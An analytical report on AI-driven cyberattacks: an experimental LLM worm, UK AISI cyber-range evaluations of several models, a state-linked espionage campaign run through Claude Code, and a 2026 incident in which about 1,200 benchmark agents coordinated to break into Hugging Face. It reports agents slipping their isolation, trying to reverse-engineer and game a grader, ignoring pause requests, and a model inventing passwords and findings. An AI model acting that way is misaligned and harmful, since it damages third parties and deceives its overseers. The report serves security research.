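The 53% figure appears to weight every host equally. Weighting every attempt equally instead gives more weight to the hosts that the worm repeatedly failed against. The rates then become 82%, 44% and 88%, and the result falls to 32%.

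A single attempt usually fails. But if each attempt had a 37% chance of success and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in three attempts would be 1 − 0.63³, or about 75%. The worm could therefore succeed often by making repeated attempts, without getting better at any single attack.

The results for individual machines show that real attempts are not independent. The table gives four of the 33 machines, with totals over all 15 runs. Its last column assumes that each success came in a different run.

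| Machine | Attempts | Times the worm gained full control | Success per attempt | Share of runs in which it fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The easiest web application | 15 | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| A network camera | 33 | 10 | 30% | 67% |
| An employee web portal | 64 | 4 | 6% | 27% |
| The hardest web server | 54 | 1 | 2% | 7% |

Some machines were much harder for this worm than others. Across all machines, about 34% of attempts led to full control. If every machine had carried that same chance, the probability of at most one success in 54 attempts on one machine would have been less than 1 in 100 million.

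This makes repetition less useful than the 75% suggests. If an attempt succeeds 70% of the time on half the machines and 4% on the rest, the average is still 37%. But three attempts would compromise 97% of the easy machines and 12% of the hard ones, or 54% overall.

The outcomes of the attempts are linked in several ways. Every copy uses the same model and guidance, so a gap in either affects them all. Some machines can be entered only with a password stored on another machine, so every attempt on them fails until a copy finds it. A failed attack can also leave the target's software broken, which spoils the next attempt. But these links can also help the worm, because a password found by one copy can make a previously hopeless target easy to enter.

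The attacks on the camera show how repetition can substitute for understanding. Most of them failed, yet the worm took over the camera in about two-thirds of the runs. No copy of the worm had to work out why earlier attacks had failed. The harness only had to register that an attack had failed, and a later attempt could use a different approach. This kind of recovery requires a reliable sign of success, failures that have little consequence, and some chance that a new attempt will go differently.

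A worm can meet these conditions fairly easily because any machine is a suitable target. They are harder for the thief at the dental firm to meet, because he wants one firm's records and every copy that reached the empty server would find nothing there.

The worm can also keep failing and retrying only while nobody is watching. It made about 66 attempts per run. If each attempt had a 1% chance of alerting someone who could stop the worm, about half of all runs would finish unnoticed. With a 5% chance, only about 3% would.

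The model did sometimes recover by finding the cause of a problem. On one machine, a copy of the worm could not install the software it needed because the researchers had made a mistake in setting up the test. The model diagnosed the fault and found another way to get the software, although its instructions did not cover this. This counts as recovery in the generalist view's sense, and the model is one that anyone can download. However, the paper presents the case as an anecdote and gives no figure for how often the model recovered this way.

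### Do small models lack knowledge or judgement?

To explain why their worm worked when earlier tests had found small models too weak, the researchers hypothesize that small models did badly mainly because they had too little information, and that a harness can supply it. They distinguish between the information available to a model, from its training or prompt, and its ability to reason and decide with that information. A small model might correctly conclude that a web server is open to a certain kind of attack, then fail because it lacks information about the exact form the attack must take.

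If this is right, an attacker has to supply narrow knowledge, and the modest general reasoning needed to use it already takes little computing power. Each side of the debate would then be partly right. A general model would still direct the attack, but it would not have to be a frontier model. The specialised knowledge could come from a collection of documents instead of a set of specialist models, and adding a document is much easier than training a model.

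The worm's mistakes give the hypothesis some support. In 66% of the failures that came after it had identified the flaw, it chose a suitable technique but carried it out wrongly, for instance with a syntax error. In another 25%, it had the right kind of flaw but could not find the flaw's exact location. It was also about as good at spotting misconfigurations and other general weaknesses (82.6%) as catalogued flaws (80.3%), although it could look up only the catalogued ones in a database.

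Better evidence comes from three hosts with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The harness therefore gave the model published information about these flaws while it was running. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%) on these hosts, compared with 32% on the other 30 hosts. For two of the three flaws, a single document with public instructions was enough.

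A model can therefore use supplied knowledge in place of trained knowledge, at least when someone has written clear instructions. The small specialist that Normann and colleagues trained solved only two of ten runs on a kind of weakness left out of its training, and written instructions might have helped it more than further training. Its tests and the worm's are too different to compare directly. The three new flaws may also have been easier to exploit than most, since one of them can be exploited almost every time by following the published method.

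Other details count against the hypothesis. The harness supplied a good deal of judgement as well as facts, since it fixed the order of the phases, limited the choice of tools and determined when to give up. The researchers added the forced changes of approach because the model otherwise kept pursuing attacks that could not work, which reflects poor judgement rather than missing facts.

The worm also did worse on web applications, where it had to work out a site's structure from the site's responses. It often invented pages and wasted steps on them. A library of known flaws cannot supply the layout of an undocumented site. The worm also failed in 53 of 54 attempts on the hardest machine, even though experts had described that machine's flaw years earlier, so a shortage of published knowledge does not explain these failures well.

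The experiment can't settle the matter because the researchers report no runs with parts of the harness removed. It would help to test the model with the same documents in a plain loop, without the separate calls, and then with the calls but without the documents. It would also help to test a frontier model in the full harness. If it did much better with the same information, the small model must have lacked more than knowledge. The researchers conclude that the design of the harness limits such systems more than the model's ability does, yet they attribute most of their own worm's failed attacks to the model's weakness at writing code.

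### Planted flaws and missing defenders

The test network was easy for the worm to spread through. Every host had at least one planted flaw and could reach every other host, and no defenses tried to stop the worm. On at least two hosts, the researchers also supplied the first login. Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, told Live Science that the worm was "at best a lab-based proof of concept" and might not work reliably against even a minimally defended company. He added that basic monitoring could detect some of its scanning and repeated attacks.

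On a real network, the worm would spend much of its time on machines it could not enter. If only one in ten machines had a flaw it could use, about 3% of its attempts would produce a copy, instead of 32%. Each target takes hundreds of calls to the model, so the failed attempts would slow the worm a great deal. According to the project page for *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, even basic barriers between parts of a network would substantially limit its reach.

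The researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the experiment as stronger evidence for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation. A criminal would have no reason to leave out concealment, so the prototype's visibility is weak evidence of how visible a real worm would be.

The researchers planted the flaws, so the test is weak evidence of how many machines such a worm would find vulnerable. It is better evidence of what the worm could do to a vulnerable machine, because they chose flaws and mistakes of kinds that real attackers exploit. The three recent flaws are important because an attacker could give the worm a new security advisory within hours, while many firms take weeks or months to install a patch. The dental firm, which had not patched a known flaw, is the kind of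 target that would suffer.

Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, said in eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026) that a corner coffee shop or a rarely used laptop might not have been worth a human attacker's time before. Such targets become interesting once an attack costs almost nothing, because they can serve as bases for attacking something else. Papernot also stressed that a human still launches the worm.

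BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic warns of AI ‘worms’ spreading across smart gadgets* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in October about small models that would spread from one internet-connected gadget to the next. The Toronto worm already reached such devices, but its model stayed on a larger machine. A worm that could carry its model with it would no longer need that machine.

### A worm that needs no reasoning

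Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, study worms that destroy or lock up data on a large scale. They argue that the bottleneck is instead developing an "elite exploit", an attack that works on widely used software, gives the attacker extensive control and spreads without anyone clicking on anything.

Their main evidence is what happened after April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked exploits of this kind that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, other attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, which Halstead and Righetti estimate caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage respectively. The exploits were the rare component. Once the attackers had them, they supplied the rest themselves, and the worms spread without a language model.

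The joining claim was true for these worms, because ordinary code connected the steps and one very good exploit made it unnecessary to reason about each machine. But even a narrow skill can be hard to develop. The experts and forecasters whom Halstead and Righetti surveyed broadly agreed that developing such an exploit is much harder than the other work, often by a factor of ten or more. The survey had only 17 to 21 people per round, and it took place before Claude Mythos, a general-purpose model, made large advances in building attacks.

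The Toronto worm instead exploits ordinary flaws and reasons afresh about each machine. It is far slower, taking a week to copy itself to about 20 machines that the researchers had made vulnerable, whereas WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days.

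## Isolated hacking tasks compared with a 32-step network attack

Unlike a worm, the thief who wants the dental firm's records has to finish a long attack on one particular network. AISI, the UK institute that built RepliBench, has measured how far models get in this kind of attack and has tested many of the same models on single hacking skills. Comparing the results shows whether models that are equally good at the single skills also get equally far in the full attack.

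### Short tasks and cyber ranges

Each of AISI's short tasks tests one skill, such as exploiting a flaw in a website, working out what a program does without its source code, or defeating weak encryption. AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need, from some technical background up to ten years or more in security. The tasks are short compared with the 32-step attack, but the longest would still take an expert 12 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* points out that even the hardest tasks test skills in isolation.

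"The Last Ones" is a cyber range that simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours. A single model does all four jobs. The network has no defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty.

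On the simplest version of the specialist view, an attack requires only skill at its parts, so two models with the same results on the short tasks should get equally far in the 32-step attack. On the generalist view, their results could differ, because the long attack also tests whether a model can choose the next step, remember a password for hours and notice that a plan has failed. A difference would count against the simplest specialist view, but it would not prove the generalist view, since the long attack might require a skill that the short tasks don't test.

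### Two open-weight models in July 2026

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models with earlier closed ones. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten attempts at the 32-step network attack.

| Open-weight model | Matched on short tasks | Lag | Result on the range | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | Got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |
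| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |

The most useful comparison is between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6, which did about equally well at all four difficulty levels on the short tasks. On the range, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps in AISI's April test. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell back further, behind a model that was not among the best at hacking even when it was released.

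So the prediction failed for both models, though the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. AISI saw broadly the same pattern on its other ranges, but it has few of them, so it treats the comparison as weaker evidence than the short tasks. The lag in months is also a coarse measure, and less informative than the difference between 11 steps and 16. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 three months apart, so falling back by one release was enough to increase GLM-5.2's lag from four months to seven.

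The short tasks allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt and the range allowed 100 million, a difference that might have favoured different models. But when AISI ran its full suite of 96 short tasks with 50 million tokens each, the two open-weight models still matched the same closed ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found in its own assessment that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to Opus 4.6's.

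The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus but, as with the worm, repeating the attack would not help if every run failed at the same step.

### Kimi K3 finishes the range without the top skill

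Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, and the UK and US government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it within a week. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. Four closed models had already done so, the best two in six and seven of their ten attempts.

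The institutes tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests one skill in depth, instead of on AISI's short tasks. The model gets a known flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, and has to build an attack from it. It earns partial credit for intermediate stages, such as making the program crash, and the top stage is running any code the attacker likes. Kimi K3 reached the top stage on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading models averaged 20. Its overall score was 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

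The three groups rank in the same order on both tests, as one would expect on the specialist view. Yet Kimi K3 took over a whole network without ever reaching the top stage on ExploitBench. The range contains planted flaws and an intended route, which evidently does not require breaking a modern browser engine. A tester who saw only the zero out of 41 might have concluded that Kimi K3 could not carry out a serious attack, which would have been wrong for weakly defended networks.

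One success in ten attempts is too little data to estimate how often Kimi K3 would succeed in general. The true rate could be below 1% or as high as about 45%.

### Small differences over 32 steps

A chain of steps magnifies small differences in skill. Suppose that a model has the same chance q of getting past every step, and that the first step it cannot pass ends the run. The average number of steps it completes out of 32 is then

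q × (1 − q³²) / (1 − q)

An average of 11 steps corresponds to a q of 92.2%, and an average of 16 to a q of 95.3%. A difference of three percentage points could easily go undetected in a suite of 70 tasks. The five-step gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 might therefore come from a slight difference in ordinary hacking skill, with no difference in planning.

The formula also predicts how often each model should finish, which provides a rough check:

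| Model | Average steps | Implied chance per step | Predicted completions in 10 runs | Actual completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 92.2% | 0.8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 95.3% | 2.2 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 95.8% | 2.5 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April version) | 22 | 97.6% | 4.6 | 3 |

The four models together should have finished about ten times but finished only four. With so few runs, the shortfall could be partly luck, but it suggests that some steps are harder than others, and that many runs end at a few difficult steps or reach the token limit before the last one. GLM-5.2 kept pace for 11 steps and then stalled, which fits this explanation better than random errors occurring at a steady rate.

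### What a stall could mean

AISI warns that the record of a run does not show why the model stopped. It may have lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or been unable to sustain a long plan. The distinction matters because somebody could train a specialist for a missing skill, but nobody has shown that narrow training can teach a model to sustain a long plan.

AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure reveals little about its ability to attack industrial systems.

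An experiment could separate the explanations. The researchers would save the network at the point where GLM-5.2 stalled, then restart the model from there with more and more help:

| What GLM-5.2 gets when it restarts | If this is the first kind of help that works, the original problem was probably |
|---|---|
| Its own full history and another chance | Bad luck |
| A clean list of the machines, passwords and results so far, instead of its history | Keeping track |
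| The same list, plus the goal of the next step | Planning |
| The same list and goal, plus a specialist that carries out the step | A missing skill |

Ten restarts of each kind, from several runs, would probably be enough to show a large effect. The researchers should also let the model continue afterwards. If GLM-5.2 lacks one skill, it should continue for a long time once someone supplies it, but if it cannot sustain a plan, it should soon stall again.

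If a model failed because it lost track of passwords, that would not be much of an obstacle for the specialist view, since ordinary code can store them, as the database in Incalmo did. The generalist view would have better evidence if the model kept failing until somebody chose its next goal.

Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, reports in *CyScenarioBench* that models commonly do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order, follow a branching operation or repair their own errors. That supports the generalist view. Tests of single tasks hide these failures, so they seem more likely to overestimate risk than to underestimate it, although Irregular argues that hiding the failures makes the tests underestimate risk.

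The evidence suggests that Kimi K3 lacks hacking skill in particular. The Decoder notes that its general results are strong while its hacking results are weak, and offers a possible explanation based on an unproven US allegation that Moonshot trained it on a competitor's outputs. If those outputs mostly covered other subjects, such as general knowledge and programming, Kimi K3 would have had less chance to learn hacking.

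### Large general-purpose models

None of this tests specialists directly, because AISI mainly evaluates general-purpose models and the open-weight models compared here are general-purpose too. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), 350 times as many as the 8-billion-parameter specialist that Kong and colleagues trained. The Toronto worm needed only one graphics processor. Kimi K3's weights would fill the memory of 18 of the same kind, even at four bits per parameter, so few people could run it at home.

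The comparison can still show whether scores on separate skills predict the result of a whole attack. If those scores predict poorly for models that have some general ability to join the steps, they will probably do no better for specialists that have less. But a program would normally coordinate a set of specialists, while AISI left the model to join the steps itself. A good program might remove the weakness that stopped GLM-5.2.

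### How the token budget changes the results

Results on both kinds of test depend on how many tokens the model may use. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), AISI researchers reanalysed earlier runs on 71 short tasks and on The Last Ones, the 32-step range. The models were told whether they had finished a task, but got no signal when they passed one of the 32 steps. All ten models tested on the short tasks were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, meaning that they were gaining at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Three of the five tested on the range were still improving at its limit of 100 million.

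The other two models levelled off on the range, probably for opposite reasons. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while a later version of Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. More tokens would presumably do little for a model in Sonnet 4.5's position, but they might help one that was still making progress when its tokens ran out. A score at a single token budget does not show which of these two cases applies.

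A low token budget also hides differences between model generations, because newer models make better use of a large one. On the short tasks, newer models solved harder problems, more reliably and with fewer tokens. An attacker or regulator who reads only low-budget scores could badly underestimate the newest models.

AISI nevertheless keeps the 2.5-million-token limit for tracking progress on short tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot estimate how long a task they can manage. Even with the limit, the later version of Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take an expert over eight hours, on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt, and did so on the sixth once AISI removed the limit.

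Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the short tasks, but Mythos Preview completed the range in only six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in three. This gap is not strong evidence that the models differ in ability, since two equally capable models would produce one at least as large more than a third of the time. The drop from the short tasks to the range is steeper than Ord's starting assumption of a constant risk of failure per hour of human working time would predict. Under that assumption, a model that completes 30% of 20-hour attacks should complete about 62% of eight-hour tasks and 49% of 12-hour ones, but GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of them.

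Something other than length therefore makes the range hard. It could be the number of machines and facts to keep track of, or the need to choose where to go next, either of which would support the generalist view. It could also be a few steps that are harder than anything in the six long tasks. The comparison uses only those six tasks, and for most of them AISI had only experts' estimates of the time needed or very few human attempts.

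Models can rank differently on short tasks than on the range. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that in AISI's first tests, GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag tasks but completed the range in two of ten runs, while Mythos Preview completed it in three. A difference of one run in ten is too small to rank the models, but it shows that a lead on the short tasks didn't guarantee a lead on the range.

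### Exploit-building catches up

Open-weight models soon gained the skill that Kimi K3 lacked. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM's developer, but outside researchers found similar results. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 of computing each. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 also completed some multi-stage attacks in Irregular's tests.

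Ament and Barry belong to the research group Epoch AI, which also estimates how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. On October 16, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. For AI ability in general, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated an average lag of four months as of May.

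The October figure is similar to AISI's lag on the range, but it comes from Epoch AI's hacking index. The index combines about fifteen benchmarks, mainly component tests, most of which measure how well a model builds attacks from known flaws. A test that emphasises a skill open-weight models learned late can therefore show a lag of six or seven months without including a long attack. This weakens the case for attributing GLM-5.2's extra three months on the range to poor planning.

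### Harder ranges in December

After July, AISI had to interrupt its highest-risk hacking tests. In August it reported that agents with internet access had acted against real people in ways their task did not allow. AISI tightened its controls and resumed most testing around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

By December AISI had a much harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no planted route to success. Two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose last run stopped because of an unrelated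 technical fault.

AISI had not placed a route in the network, so the models had to find one themselves. Success on this test is therefore better evidence that models can join separate steps into an attack than success on The Last Ones. The test still had no defenders, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

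Irregular had tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on single skills, which allows the same kind of comparison as in July:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a network, separate tasks | 100% | 94% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws, separate tasks | 100% | 85% |
| Evading detection, separate tasks | 52% | 51% |
| Zero Energy, completed runs | All | None |

The scores on separate tasks in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* do not suggest a difference as large as that between always and never completing the 32-step attack. But compounding could produce much of that difference. A model that succeeds at each step 94% of the time would finish all 32 steps about 14% of the time, and one that succeeds 85% of the time would finish less than 1% of the time. A score of 100% also does not show how much harder a task GPT-6 Astra could have solved. The comparison shows that tests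 of separate skills can miss a large difference in what models can do, but it does not show that the difference is in planning.

Open-weight models have also improved. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new ranges with stronger security measures. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, four to five months after Mythos 5, and AISI judges that this gap has broadly held since July. On one of the new ranges, every machine runs antivirus software and has weaker login methods disabled. A successful run cost about $42, according to Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

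Maier describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before releasing the weights. If the reduction worked, the model kept up with Mythos 5 across whole networks despite being weakened in one of the skills that component tests measure most often.

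## Two real operations carried out by general-purpose agents

AISI built the networks in its tests and gave the models their goals. General-purpose agents have also broken into real organisations, and detailed accounts of two of these operations show who did what. In the first, people chose the targets and made the main decisions. In the second, which nobody planned, the agents assigned one another tasks.

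### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation detected in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reports that a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy called the attribution "unfounded speculation" and that independent agencies had not confirmed it.

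The group split the work like this:

| Stage | What Claude did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Almost nothing | Which organisation to attack |
| Getting in | Surveyed the target's systems, found a flaw, built an attack and tested it | Whether to go ahead with the attack |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and worked out what each one opened | Whether to use them, especially on sensitive systems |
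| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by their value to a spy | What to take and keep |
| Keeping records | Wrote up systems, passwords and progress throughout | Apparently, when to hand access to other teams |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, and that people had to step in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude worked in a database for 2 to 6 hours, while a person spent 5 to 20 minutes on the task. At its busiest, Claude made several requests per second, too many for a person to have directed each one.

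These percentages measure the volume of work, which is a poor guide to how much the people mattered. A program that always answers yes could have replaced them if they approved nearly everything Claude proposed, but if they often refused or changed the plan, they supplied judgement that the agents lacked. Anthropic's report does not include how often they refused. Anthropic could also see only the work that passed through Claude, so if the group did other work elsewhere, the human share may have been larger than it appears.

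The group's own software tracked each attack, moved it from one phase to the next and combined the results. Copies of Claude acted as sub-agents, each with a separate technical task, such as checking passwords or extracting data, and without the wider context of the attack. The report is less clear about who broke the attack into these tasks. One passage says Claude did, while another describes Claude as an engine inside a larger system that followed the operators' instructions. Perhaps the group fixed the phases and Claude divided the work within them.

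The group relied mostly on common open-source hacking tools and wrote its own code mainly to connect them. Anthropic concludes that offensive ability increasingly comes from coordinating ordinary components. The tools fit the specialist view, but a general-purpose model operated all of them.

### Invented passwords and missing evidence

Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed to have found, and Anthropic regards this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

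Some of this checking is easy to automate. A short program can test a password, because the login either works or fails. Deciding whether a document is secret is harder, since it depends on what the public already knows. At the dental firm, an invented password would waste a minute of the thief's time. But an agent that mistook a list of clinics from the firm's website for the customer records might stop there and report success.

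Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reported that experts disagreed about how autonomous the operation was. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported that both Anthropic and outside experts think effective attacks of this kind still need skilled people. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* stressed that human hackers monitored the agents. These reports are consistent with Anthropic's estimate, because a skilled person may need only a few minutes to make a good decision.

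The lack of technical evidence is a more serious problem. Reports on hacking campaigns usually list traces, such as the attackers' tools and computers, that let other organisations work out whether they were victims too. Anthropic published none, as *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* pointed out. Outsiders therefore have little way to check the division of labour, and must rely on the company that sells the model for the 80–90% figure.

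The AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to have open models regulated out of existence, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. His accusation is about Anthropic's motive and does not identify an error in the report. Anthropic also disclosed that its model invented passwords, which the company would probably have left out if it only wanted to make the model look formidable.

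### How 1,200 agents came to work together

The attack on Hugging Face began in July 2026, when OpenAI ran two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden flag. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, which left many agents with a test they could not pass. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

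On July 8, an agent with an impossible task found it could leave messages where other agents would see them, and asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using this message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 participants and over 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They attribute about 95% of the agents to an unreleased research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol.

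The agents soon worked out how to produce correct flags without solving the tasks. But they believed that a grader would check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for a general way to get such answers accepted. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to learn how the grading worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

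Hugging Face still suffered real damage. OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access in several parts of the company's systems.

### Who gave out the work

About ten hours after the board started, a second agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger remaining budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the second agent became the main coordinator. It decided in its reasoning to find a way to delegate, "not own everything".

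This coordinator sent hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 20% of the assignments on the board on July 9, and about 5% by July 11, when other coordinators had become more active. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work directly or indirectly from this coordinator.

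Several roles emerged within a few days:

| Role | What the agent did | How it came to have the role |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Set up lines of work and assigned agents to them | Inherited notes from a predecessor, or made a breakthrough that others wanted to build on |
| Owner | Took responsibility for one line of work or one shared file | A coordinator appointed it, or it claimed the job |
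| Recruiter | Found agents willing to run risky experiments | A coordinator gave it the job |
| Volunteer | Ran an experiment that could end its own run | Often had little budget left or thought its own task was lost |
| Worker in a "lane" | Pursued one part of the Hugging Face attack | A coordinator assigned it, or it joined without being asked |

Different agents carried out different steps of the attack. The founder of the board noticed that a restricted dataset on Hugging Face might be useful and asked whether anyone could get access. A second agent found working login details that somebody had left exposed on the internet, and the next day it discovered a flaw that let it read data from a Hugging Face server. A third agent reproduced the result and shared it, and a fourth set up a place on the board to organise the work. Hundreds of agents then stopped what they were doing and joined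 in. That afternoon, another agent became the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and it went on to coordinate much of the attack.

The agents also invented rules for working together, which let them mark a shared resource as on hold, veto a plan or name an owner. Two agents separately came up with personal mailboxes, and the second version spread. In one team, the owner of a shared file stopped responding after the file disappeared. A teammate had a backup but hesitated, because only the owner was supposed to make changes. The teammate looked up what the team had done in an earlier emergency, announced a countdown and, when nobody objected, replaced the file. The owner later returned, thanked the teammate and kept the replacement.

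### What a single agent probably could not have done

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Their best evidence comes from experiments that ended the run of the agent conducting them. An agent stops when it submits its answer, so it never sees what happens next. On the board, agents near the end of their budgets could volunteer to submit answers in a way that let the others learn something about the grading. One such volunteer got suggestions or files from about a dozen other agents, and its experiment revealed part of the grading process after many earlier attempts had failed.

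The investigators qualify this conclusion. They did not run experiments to show how difficult the milestones were for one agent. The group of agents also did not achieve its main aim during the days they studied, and the investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

Some of the group's advantage may have come from sharing results rather than from dividing the work. Suppose an attack needs two breakthroughs, and each agent has a 0.5% chance of making each one. A single agent would make both about once in 40,000 attempts, so if 700 agents worked separately, the chance that any of them would succeed would be less than 2%. If they shared every result, each breakthrough would need only one lucky agent, and the chance of getting both would rise to 94%. Sharing requires a place to post results, which ordinary code can provide, and agents that can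 use what they find there, but no coordinator or assigned roles.

### Duplicated work and ignored holds

The main coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts". Agents also interfered with each other's work. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, got no reply and went ahead. Another put the group's code on hold, then found that somebody had changed it anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes a complaint that one agent's programs kept blocking the queue other agents needed and that it had ignored requests to pause. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action, the group began signing messages to show who had written them.

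Its response to unexpected problems was uneven. On July 9, an agent reported that its machine had crashed and restarted for no obvious reason. Others blamed a shortage of memory, then dropped the theory when the same thing happened to agents with memory to spare. The coordinator put another agent in charge of the problem, but that agent made little progress. After two larger waves of restarts, a different agent built a system that recorded when each restart happened. Several agents made confident predictions about the next wave, and one persuaded others to hurry an experiment because of a forecast that turned out to be wrong.

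When Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13, one agent correctly reported that its login details no longer worked. Another wrongly blamed maintenance or an overloaded service and decided to wait.

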